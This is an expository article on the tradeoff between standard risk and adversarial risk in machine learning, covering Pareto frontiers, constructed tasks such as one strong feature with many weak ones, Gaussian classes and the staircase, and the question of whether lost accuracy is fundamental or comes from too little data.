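# Fundamental and algorithmic tradeoffs between standard risk and adversarial risk

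## Standard risk, adversarial risk and the two kinds of tradeoff

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a guess about it, such as the name of the object shown. Predictors that do very well on fresh inputs are often easy to fool. Someone who knows the predictor can usually change its answer by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which fits the predictor to altered versions of the training examples. It helps, but the resulting predictors often make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

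Some of that loss may be unavoidable for any predictor, regardless of the data and computing power available. The rest would then come from the training method, a shortage of examples or the kind of predictor used. Researchers disagree about the proportions, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions.

### The two risks

Let x stand for an input, written as a list of d numbers, and y for its true label. Pairs (x, y) come at random from a distribution that the learner usually does not know. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores how badly the prediction f(x) misses y. For numerical labels the usual choice is the squared difference; for classes it is often the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The standard risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a fresh, unchanged input:

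SR(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

For the adversarial risk, an imagined adversary adds a change δ to each fresh input and picks the δ that makes the loss as large as the perturbation budget ε allows:

AR(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Under the 0–1 loss, SR is the error rate, 1 − SR is the standard accuracy and 1 − AR is the robust accuracy. The adversary in this definition is strong because it chooses δ after seeing both the model and the data point, as Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. The label y does not change, so the definition makes sense only for budgets too small to change the true class, for example by turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

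The bars in ‖δ‖ denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_d², and a bound on it limits the total change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ in absolute value, and a bound on it limits each number separately, so the adversary can change every number by the full amount at once. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 permits a barely visible shift in every number, and the combined shift has an ℓ2 length of up to 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.7. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1.7 could make that same change, but could instead turn a single black pixel bright red.

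An adversarial risk therefore means little without a stated norm and budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, treats both as part of the specification of robustness. Neither norm matches human perception exactly. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations, translations and smooth distortions as other changes an adversary might make, and say the right set of changes depends on the application.

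AR can never be lower than SR, because the adversary may always choose δ = 0 and leave the input unchanged. The worst-case loss on every input is therefore at least the ordinary loss, and the same holds for the averages. In classification, AR − SR is the probability that f classifies an input correctly but some permitted change would alter its answer, as Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) recall from earlier work in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. A predictor that gives every input the same answer has no gap, but it is useless because AR also counts its ordinary mistakes.

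The inequality also limits how large the tradeoff can be. The predictor with the lowest AR has a standard risk no higher than that AR. If some predictor classified nearly everything correctly under attack, it would also be nearly perfect on unchanged inputs, and there would be almost no tradeoff.

### Adversarial training and its two budgets

A learner cannot compute either risk, because the distribution is unknown. What it has is n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n). Standard training chooses the parameters θ of a predictor f_θ so as to make the average loss on these examples small. Adversarial training replaces each loss by its worst case:

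minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε_train of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This is a min-max problem, with a maximisation for every training example inside a minimisation over θ. In practice, a program alternates between searching for damaging changes to the current examples and adjusting θ to lower the loss on the changed examples. The extra search makes training considerably slower.

The learner chooses the training budget ε_train in this formula, whereas the budget ε in the definition of AR describes the adversary that the finished predictor will face, so the two can differ. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, hold the test budget ε fixed and vary ε_train from zero upwards, which yields a family of predictors that all face the same adversary. Setting ε_train = 0 gives standard training. With unlimited data and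 perfect optimisation, setting ε_train = ε is the best choice for minimising AR, because the training objective then coincides with AR. With finite data, this choice is no longer guaranteed to be the best.

### The plane of the two risks

Each predictor can be plotted as a point with its SR on the horizontal axis and its AR on the vertical. All points lie on or above the diagonal, since AR is at least SR. A point is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does at least as well on both risks and strictly better on one. These points form the Pareto frontier, the lower-left edge of the region that predictors can reach. The predictor with the lowest SR is at the left end of the frontier. If the learner may choose among all functions and the loss is 0–1, this is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every input. The predictor with the lowest AR is at the lower end. Moving along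 the frontier between these ends lowers one risk and raises the other.

The frontier can also be a single point, where one predictor minimises both risks and there is no tradeoff. Mehrabi and colleagues give an example with two classes whose inputs follow round Gaussian distributions with opposite centres. Their adversary shifts the distribution of inputs as a whole, under a limit on the root-mean-square size of the shift. If the shift is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the linear classifier that points along the line between the two centres minimises both risks. In their computed example with the ℓ∞ norm, there is a tradeoff even though the data have the same form.

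One can trace a frontier by minimising the weighted sum λ·SR + AR for various weights λ ≥ 0. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −λ, and minimising the sum means sliding this line down and to the left until it only just touches the region. As λ increases, the line gets steeper and the point of contact moves from the low-AR end towards the low-SR end. For any λ above zero the minimiser is Pareto optimal, because a predictor with a lower value of one risk and no higher value of the other would have a lower sum. At λ = 0 only AR counts, so if several predictors have equally low AR, the method may return one with a higher SR than necessary.

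The converse, that every frontier point minimises the sum for some λ, requires the region to be convex once every point above or to the right of one of its members is added. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state this condition in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a paper on engineering design. Where the frontier bends inwards, the sliding line touches the region on either side of the bend and misses the points in it. Three hypothetical predictors are enough to show this.

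| Predictor | SR | AR | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

B is Pareto optimal, since A has a higher AR and C a higher SR. But no weight λ selects B, because it beats A only for λ below about 0.53 and beats C only for λ above 1.7. Minimising AR among predictors whose SR is capped at 0.20 does find B. According to De Weer and colleagues, capping one objective can recover every Pareto optimal point, whatever the shape of the frontier.

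For linear predictors with squared loss, minimizing the weighted sum reaches the whole frontier, with the low-SR end approached as λ goes to infinity. This is because both risks are convex in θ, since maxima and averages of convex functions are convex. The 0–1 loss and the loss of a neural network are not convex in θ, so a curve drawn with weighted sums may have gaps in those cases.

### Fundamental and algorithmic tradeoffs

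The fundamental tradeoff is the Pareto frontier over a stated class of predictors, given full knowledge of the data distribution and unlimited computation. The algorithmic tradeoff is the curve of (SR, AR) pairs that one learning method reaches from finite data as its settings vary, for instance as ε_train increases. Javanmard and colleagues drew this distinction explicitly for linear regression. The algorithmic curve cannot fall below the frontier for the class the method chooses from, but it may lie far above that frontier. It also need not slope downwards throughout, since changing a setting can lower both risks or raise both.

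Whether a tradeoff is fundamental depends on the class of predictors. Adding predictors to a class adds points to the plane and removes none, so the frontier over all functions lies on or below the frontier over linear functions, and a tradeoff that is fundamental for linear functions can disappear for a richer class. For example, if the class also includes predictors that choose at random between A and C in the table, one of them has an SR of 0.20 and an AR of at most 0.45, so B drops off the frontier.

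Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare two results that show how much the tradeoff can depend on the class of classifiers allowed. Preetum Nakkiran's result concerns linear classifiers on a particular problem, where AR + SR^γ ≥ 1 for some positive γ, so AR must approach 1 as SR approaches 0. Their own result allows any classifier. Under regularity conditions on the data, the boundary of the most robust classifier stays within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This result bounds the distance between boundaries, not the difference in risk, but it makes a drastic conflict between the two risks unlikely at small budgets on such data.

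*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) gives a lower bound on the sum of standard and adversarial risk that holds for every predictor f, and so for any class. When the loss is half the squared difference between f(x) and y, SR(f) + AR(f) is at least L(f)/6, where L(f) is the average, over inputs, of the square of the largest change in f(x) that the adversary can cause. The bound holds because a prediction that changes a lot cannot be close to y both before and after the change. If every accurate predictor in the class is highly sensitive to small input changes, robustness requires giving up some accuracy, however much data there is. The bound does not imply this tradeoff if some accurate predictor is smooth.

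Another curve, the best that any method could do with n examples, lies between the frontier and the curve of any one method. It is usually defined by judging each method by its worst result over a family of distributions, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the same predictor will look perfect on a distribution for which that predictor happens to be right. Zhang and colleagues computed such a curve, up to constant factors, for families in which the probability of a label varies smoothly with the input and only a limited share of inputs are close to a toss-up. They capped the excess of SR over the Bayes classifier's risk at s and looked for the lowest possible excess of AR over that same Bayes risk.

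In their simplest example the input is a single number, the label probability changes at a bounded rate, and the share of inputs whose label probability lies within t of one half is at most proportional to √t. The lowest adversarial excess is then of order n^(−1/2), a purely statistical term, plus a term that depends on the cap:

| Cap s on the excess standard risk | Extra adversarial excess |
|---|---|
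| below ε^(3/2) | ε^(1/2) |
| between ε^(3/2) and ε^(3/4) | ε · s^(−1/3) |
| above ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) |

In the middle range, a learner can halve the adversarial term by tolerating eight times as much excess SR. Tightening the cap below this range or loosening it above the range has no further effect on that term. The cap cannot go below a constant times n^(−1/2), because no method has a lower worst-case excess SR.

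With ε = n^(−1/2), a method that keeps its excess SR at the best possible rate has an adversarial excess of order n^(−1/3), while a method without that constraint would reach n^(−3/8). The ratio of the two grows like n^(1/24), which is a modest 1.8 or so at a million examples if one ignores the constants. Even full knowledge of the distribution would not remove all of the adversarial excess, because for the worst distribution in the family, every classifier has an AR that exceeds the Bayes risk by an amount of order ε^(3/4).

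### Where an excess can come from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a trained predictor into three parts, and the same bookkeeping works for the weighted sum of two risks. Fix λ and write J(f) = λ·SR(f) + AR(f). Let f* minimise J over all functions, and let f_F minimise it over the model class F, the set from which the method may choose. Let f_n be the member of F that minimises the average over the n training examples that stands in for J, and let f̃ be the predictor that the computer actually returns. Then

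J(f̃) − J(f*) = [J(f_F) − J(f*)] + [J(f_n) − J(f_F)] + [J(f̃) − J(f_n)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the class of predictors. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having finite data. The third is the optimisation error, which arises when the computation stops short of the minimum or the inner search misses the most damaging changes. A richer class lowers the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error. The optimisation error can be negative, because f_n is the best predictor for the training examples, not for new inputs; *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) lists early stopping among the important techniques in adversarial training. The identity assumes that the method is meant to minimise J, as plain adversarial training with ε_train = ε is when λ = 0. A method with a different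 objective can miss the frontier even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Whether a conflict counts as fundamental also depends on the choice of reference, so two authors can agree on every number and still disagree about it. If one measures the excess from the frontier over F instead of the frontier over all functions, the approximation error is zero by definition, and the limitations of the model class count as part of the "fundamental" tradeoff.

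Even when all three errors are zero, adversarial training may raise SR because f* lies away from the low-SR end of the frontier. The loss of standard accuracy seen in practice therefore has four possible sources, the frontier and the three errors. Tsipras and colleagues attribute it to the frontier itself. They constructed a data distribution on which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, even with infinite data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) points to estimation error, using a convex learning problem in which a single predictor is optimal on both risks but adversarial training on finite data still hurts standard accuracy. According to Morris and colleagues, Nakkiran attributes the loss to approximation error: a predictor that is both accurate and robust may exist, but outside the simple classes in which people look for it. A related view attributes the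 loss to optimisation error. Such a predictor may lie within the class, and the data may suffice to identify it, but no feasible computation finds it.

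## The view that the conflict lies in the task itself

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that no single function minimizes both standard risk and adversarial risk. More data or better training could then bring a learner closer to the best possible tradeoff, but could not remove the conflict.

Tsipras and colleagues argue for this view partly from an experiment with training sets of different sizes. On small samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved standard accuracy. The benefit faded as the samples grew, and with enough data the adversarially trained classifiers did worse on unchanged images than the standard ones. If a shortage of data were the only cause, the loss should shrink with more data. In the data distribution they constructed, the conflict remains even with unlimited data.

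### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 numerical features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent normal variables, each with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average alone is therefore more accurate than one that uses x₁ alone, which is right 95% of the time.

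The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η, or 0.06 here. That is far too little to flip x₁, but it is enough to subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their means from ηy to −ηy, so they look just as they do in an unperturbed example of the other class. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%.

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two sources of information and escape. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can: a classifier with standard error e has a robust accuracy of at most

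e · p/(1 − p)

The proof needs only the attack just described. Let s be the sign of the weak features' mean, so that s = y on an unchanged input and s = −y after the attack. For any classifier, let A be the probability that it answers −s when x₁ = s, and B the probability that it answers −s when x₁ = −s, each averaged over the two values of s.

- On unchanged inputs the answer −s is wrong, and x₁ = s with probability p. Hence e = pA + (1 − p)B.
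- After the attack the answer −s is right, and x₁ = s with probability 1 − p. The accuracy is therefore (1 − p)A + pB.

Multiplying e by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least the accuracy under attack. Accuracy under the worst permitted attack can be no higher, which proves the bound.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the cap is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ attains it. Mixing this classifier with the averaging classifier reaches the points in between. If η = 5/√d, the averaging classifier almost never errs on unchanged inputs, and a predictor that uses x₁ for a random fifth of inputs and the average for the rest has 99% standard accuracy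 and 19% robust accuracy. The frontier is therefore very nearly a straight line from (SR 0, AR 1) to (SR 0.05, AR 0.05).

The proof does not depend on the training data or the form of the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed training on this task when the learner knows the whole distribution. They used a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, and assumed that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training then gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both measures.

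The result depends heavily on the budget of 2η. Suppose η = 10/√d and the adversary has a budget of only 1.5η. Consider a classifier that follows the sign of the weak average when its absolute value is larger than 0.75η, and follows x₁ otherwise. On unchanged inputs, the average nearly always exceeds this cutoff with the correct sign. An attack can bring its absolute value below the cutoff but can rarely push it past the cutoff with the wrong sign, so the classifier falls back on x₁, which the adversary cannot flip. With p = 0.95, this classifier has an SR of about 0.03% and an AR of about 5.6%. No classifier could get its AR below 5%, because the adversary can always erase the weak signal. So at three quarters of the original budget, there is hardly any conflict between SR and AR. The conflict becomes severe only once the adversary can make the weak features of one class look like those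 of the other.

### Attacks that cross into the other class

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example. The input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε with alternating labels divide this interval. The Bayes classifier labels every input correctly, so its SR is 0. But every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its AR is 1. A classifier that always answers +1 has an SR and an AR of one half.

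No classifier has a lower AR than that. We can pair each stripe with its neighbour, and each input with the point ε away in the paired stripe. If a classifier gives an input's correct label everywhere within ε of that input, it also gives that label at the partner point, where it is wrong. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the standard error. This is the bound of Tsipras and colleagues with p = ½, where the strong feature carries no information.

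Zhang and colleagues use the example to introduce a way of splitting the adversarial risk:

AR = SR + boundary error

The boundary error equals AR − SR, the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the striped task, the sum of standard risk and boundary error is 0 + 1 for the Bayes classifier and ½ + 0 for the constant classifier. This decomposition led to TRADES, a training method that minimises an ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for predictions that change when the input is perturbed by at most ε. In the striped task, the solution approaches the Bayes classifier as the penalty's weight shrinks and the constant classifier as it grows.

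An obvious objection to the stripes example is that the budget is large enough to change an input's true class. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. Once the weak features point to the other class, an observer who knew the distribution would usually guess that class, because the average of the weak features is more reliable than x₁.

Whether that bet counts as a mistake depends on what determines the correct label. Suppose someone pads a malicious program with harmless-looking code until it resembles ordinary software. The program is still malicious, so a filter that relies on the statistics of ordinary software misclassifies it. But if the correct label is defined as the more probable class given the input, then the adversary has changed the correct label, and it makes little sense to call the bet a mistake.

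Under the 0–1 loss, if no permitted change could move a correctly classified input across the Bayes classifier's boundary, the classifier's AR would equal its SR, and no predictor could have a lower AR or SR. The two risks can therefore conflict over all functions only if a noticeable share of inputs lies near that boundary. Overlapping classes meet this requirement without contrived stripes.

### The exact frontier for two Gaussian classes

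Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the whole frontier for two such classes. Inputs from classes +1 and −1 follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ respectively, both with variance 1 in every direction. A share π of the inputs belongs to class +1. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length of μ.

The key step is to show that for every classifier there is a linear one whose standard and adversarial risks are both at least as low. Let t = xᵀμ/‖μ‖ be the position of an input x along the line through the two centres. The linear classifier outputs +1 when t exceeds a threshold c.

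To see why it is enough to consider these classifiers, take any classifier and let S₋ be the set of inputs it labels −1. For class +1, the standard error is the probability of S₋. The error under attack is the probability of S₋ after it is widened by ε in every direction, since the adversary can push any input within that margin into S₋. Among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when widened. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is related to the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary for a given area.

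So one can replace S₋ with a half-space t ≤ a that has the same probability under class +1. The standard error for that class stays the same, and its error under attack does not rise. Similarly, a half-space t ≥ b can replace S₊, the set where the classifier outputs +1, without raising either error for class −1.

The two half-spaces leave no gap between them. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, which implies that among all sets as probable as S₋ under class +1, the half-space t ≤ a has the highest probability under class −1. Its probability under class −1 is therefore at least that of S₋, which equals the probability of t < b, so a ≥ b. Any threshold c between b and a gives a proper linear classifier, and because it shrinks both half-spaces, neither risk increases.

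What remains is arithmetic with one threshold. Write m for the length of μ and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

SR(c) = π Φ(c − m) + (1 − π) Φ(−c − m)

AR(c) = π Φ(c − m + ε) + (1 − π) Φ(−c − m + ε)

The second formula is the first with m − ε in place of m, so the attack has the same effect as moving each centre towards the other by ε. With q = ln((1 − π)/π), the threshold q/(2m) minimises SR and q/(2(m − ε)) minimises AR. Both risks rise as the threshold moves away from the interval between these values, so the frontier consists of the thresholds in that interval.

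Dobriban and colleagues plot the case m = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The formulas give the following values.

| Threshold c | SR | AR | Share of the rare class missed without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (lowest SR) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| 0.85 | 11.4% | 19.8% | 44% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50% |
| 1.20 | 12.7% | 18.7% | 58% |
| 1.39 (lowest AR) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

A classifier that ignores the input and always predicts the more common class has an SR and an AR of 20%. The Bayes classifier's AR is higher than 20%. Even the most robust classifier's AR is only 1.4 percentage points lower, and it misclassifies most of the rare class to get there. The attack brings the classes closer together, which makes the input less informative, so the best prediction depends more on which class is more common.

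The first steps along the frontier raise SR only slightly. Raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1.00 lowers AR by 1.7 points and raises SR by 0.6. Raising it further to 1.39 lowers AR by only another 0.6 points and raises SR by 1.9. SR is flat near its minimum, so a small departure from the Bayes classifier barely increases it. The distance between the two best thresholds is qε/(2m(m − ε)), which for small budgets is proportional to ε, as in the bound that Morris and colleagues proved for smooth boundaries.

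Because the half-space argument covers every classifier, a deep network trained on any amount of data would still land on or above this curve.

### When the conflict vanishes

If the two classes are equally common, q and both thresholds are zero. The frontier then shrinks to one point, with an SR of Φ(−m) and an AR of Φ(−m + ε). For m = 1 and ε = 0.5, these are 15.9% and 30.9%.

Mehrabi and colleagues found no tradeoff under the ℓ2 norm, even for classes of unequal size. Their result is consistent with the tradeoff shown here because they allow only linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, so c = 0. Only the direction can then vary, and both risks fall as it turns towards μ, whether the adversary is theirs or the one used here. The restriction removes the conflict because it excludes the classifiers at both ends of the frontier. In the example with a 20% minority, the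 best classifier it allows has an SR of 15.9% and an AR of 30.9%, both far worse than in any row of the table.

With three classes, standard risk and adversarial risk can conflict even when the classes are equally common. Suppose the classes have centres at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, each with variance 1, and the perturbation budget ε is 0.4. The Bayes classifier puts its thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, which gives a standard risk of 41.1% and an adversarial risk of 61.4%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and divides the line at 0 has a standard risk of 43.9% and an adversarial risk of 51.6%. The Bayes classifier does worse under attack because its middle region is so narrow that an adversary can push most inputs out of it. Dobriban and colleagues show that the most robust classifier with two thresholds either never predicts the middle class or gives it a region more than 2ε wide,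 and that a tiny change in the class proportions can switch it from one to the other.

Whether the two risks conflict also depends on the shape of the noise. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Bayes classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. Under an ℓ2 adversary, the most robust classifier weights them by (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the adversary's budget. The two weight vectors point in the same direction exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that noise along the line between the centres is uncorrelated with noise across it. Otherwise, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy even with infinite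 data.

In an example with two uncorrelated features, the first has mean ±2 and variance 1, and the second has mean ±0.5 and variance 0.04. The second feature has a small signal but very little noise, so the Bayes classifier gives it a weight of 12.5 and the first a weight of 2. This classifier has an SR of 0.07%, but its AR is 11.0% at ε = 0.5. The most robust classifier gives the second feature a weight of about 2.4 and the first about 1.7, and has an SR of 0.5% and an AR of 3.8%. As in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the best standard classifier relies on a precise signal small enough for the adversary to tamper with.

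Under the ℓ∞ norm, the conditions for avoiding a tradeoff are stricter. In effect, the adversary pulls every feature's mean towards zero by ε. Dobriban and colleagues proved that, for any class proportions, if the noise is uncorrelated and the same in all features, the best linear weights are these shrunken means, with any mean smaller than ε set to zero. When the classes are equally common, the direction of the weights stays the same only if all nonzero means are equally large. For example, if one mean is 2 and another is 1, ε = 0.5 changes the ratio of their weights from 2:1 to 3:1.

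Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the exact condition for equally common classes and any covariance. There must be a number c, at least as large as ε, such that

- every feature with a nonzero weight in the Bayes classifier has a mean of size exactly c and the same sign as its weight, and
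- every feature with zero weight has a mean of size at most c.

They consider it highly unlikely that real data would meet this condition. However, they also show that the resulting conflict is small when the budget is small, because the extra SR of the most robust classifier grows at most in proportion to ε². Few people would care about the tradeoff when the means are 2 and 1, as above, the variances are 1 and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier then has an SR of 1.27% and an AR of 5.88%, while the most robust classifier has an SR of 1.34% and an AR of 5.69%.

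The ε² bound is compatible with the drastic result of Tsipras and colleagues because it covers smaller budgets. For equally strong, independent features with mean η and variance 1, it applies to budgets up to η/2, a quarter of the budget in their theorem.

A Bayes classifier's standard risk is highest when the classes are equally common, since imbalance makes guessing easier. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also found that, with a large enough budget, a slight imbalance instead raises the standard risk of the most robust classifier. In one dimension with m = 1 and ε = 0.7, moving from an even split to 40:60 lowers the Bayes classifier's standard risk from 15.9% to 15.4% but raises that of the most robust classifier from 15.9% to 17.7%.

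### From constructed tasks to real ones

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that sufficient data and the right method always yield a predictor that is best on both risks. The Gaussian results go further, showing that the two risks usually conflict in that setting and that only a special symmetry prevents it. But they also show that the size of the conflict depends on the budget and on how the signal is spread over the features, ranging from a few hundredths of a percentage point to nearly all of the robust accuracy. The existence of a conflict therefore does not explain a particular image classifier's loss of accuracy.

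People seem to be a counterexample to this view, since they recognise objects well and tiny changes to a picture do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people disregard. That explanation would fit their theory, but it is a conjecture, and mislabelled or ambiguous pictures could also explain why people score lower.

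They also looked for their mechanism in real data by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most correlated pixels also produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness. Linear classifiers on these digits therefore behave much as the constructed task predicts, but the experiment leaves open whether a richer function could separate fives from sevens accurately and robustly.

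Proving that a real task has a fundamental conflict requires knowing how the labels are distributed over all the inputs the adversary can reach, and nobody knows this for photographs. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, as measurements on several benchmarks suggest, then some function makes no standard or adversarial errors.

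## The view that the conflict comes from too little data

Even if some function makes no errors with or without an attack, a learner has to find it from a limited number of examples. Many functions fit the examples equally well, and adversarial training may pick one that is less accurate on new inputs than the one standard training picks. On this view, the lost accuracy is an estimation error that should disappear with enough data.

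### What a perfect fit rules out

Aditi Raghunathan, Sang Michael Xie and three co-authors argue for this view in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, starting from the following accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | – | 100% |
| Standard accuracy, new images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
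| Robust accuracy, new images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained network classifies every training image correctly, even under attack, and the 7.9 points of lost accuracy appear only on new images. The network was therefore large enough to fit the training images along with their permitted changes, and training ran long enough to find such a fit.

However, a perfect fit does not rule out a fundamental conflict. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the adversary can shift each feature by only 0.06. A flexible function could therefore fit any realistic training set perfectly under attack, even though the two risks conflict sharply on new inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues reject a fundamental conflict for photographs on other grounds, arguing that the usual perturbations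 are too small to change the best answer.

The table also does not show whether the data or the optimiser is at fault. The optimiser may reach a poor network among the many that fit the data. To separate these two explanations, they constructed a problem that is easy to optimise.

### The staircase

The input is a single number, and the true function rounds it to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers from 0 to s − 1, and the rest lie ε above or below one of these numbers. The adversary can move an input among the three points k − ε, k and k + ε on the same stair. The correct output is k at all three, so the staircase function has both the lowest possible standard risk and adversarial risk.

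The learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The pieces are short enough for the curve to pass through every point of the staircase, so the model class contains a perfect predictor. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on curvature. This is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

With few examples, nearly all of them whole numbers, standard training finds a straight line. The line is slightly wrong between whole numbers, but those points are rare, and it is right even on stairs missing from the training set. Robust training has to flatten the curve around each stair in the training set, which bends the curve and makes its predictions worse elsewhere.

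Suppose there are ten stairs, numbered 0 to 9, and we have noiseless examples only for stairs 0 to 4. If the robust curve has to be flat over a short interval around each of these, its smoothest continuation is a horizontal line at height 4. At stair 9 it predicts 4, a squared error of 25, while the straight line correctly predicts 9.

In the simulations, five stairs carry most of the probability. With 40 examples, the robust fit has a higher SR than the standard fit. With 25,000, the training set covers every stair and the robust fit comes close to the true staircase. Its SR is then lower than the standard fit's, because it also gets the points between whole numbers right. For each sample size, the researchers gave each method the penalty weight that minimised its own test error, so a badly chosen penalty does not explain the result.

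Robust training does not always hurt at small sample sizes. With a constant function in place of the staircase, robust training had the lower standard risk at every sample size, since forcing equal predictions at neighbouring points averages out label noise. Robust training hurts in the staircase problem because the robust function is much more complicated than a simple rule that works for most inputs.

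*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that this harm has no upper limit. In its construction, the number of stairs s grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the curve must be flat over whole intervals. The standard fit's SR shrinks to zero, while the ratio of the robust fit's SR to the standard fit's grows at least as fast as s².

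### How correct examples can mislead

Adversarial training in effect adds altered copies of the training examples, with the original labels. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that these copies can raise SR even when the labels are correct and the task is linear regression without noise. A numerical version of their three-feature example shows how.

Let the true function be y = x₁ + x₃, with weights (1, 0, 1). The features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1, 10 and 1. The adversary may add or subtract the vector (1, 1, −1), which leaves x₁ + x₃ unchanged, so the true function's SR and AR are both zero. The learner has one training example, (0, 0, 1) with label 1. Infinitely many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest.

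That gives the weights (0, 0, 1). This predictor ignores x₁ and has an SR of 1. Fitting the altered copy (1, 1, 0) as well, whose correct label is also 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the shortest solution is then (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now halfway to its true value, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to ½. An error in the second weight adds ten times as much to SR as an equal error in the first, because the second feature has ten times the variance. SR therefore rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75.

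| Method | Weights | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| With the altered copy | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Plot the first weight on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The standard fit is at the origin and the truth is at (1, 0). The altered copy restricts the learner to the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the point on that line nearest the origin is (½, ½). In ordinary distance, this point is closer to the truth than the origin is. But SR is the squared distance after the vertical axis is stretched by a factor of √10, and after that stretch (½, ½) is farther from the truth than the origin is.

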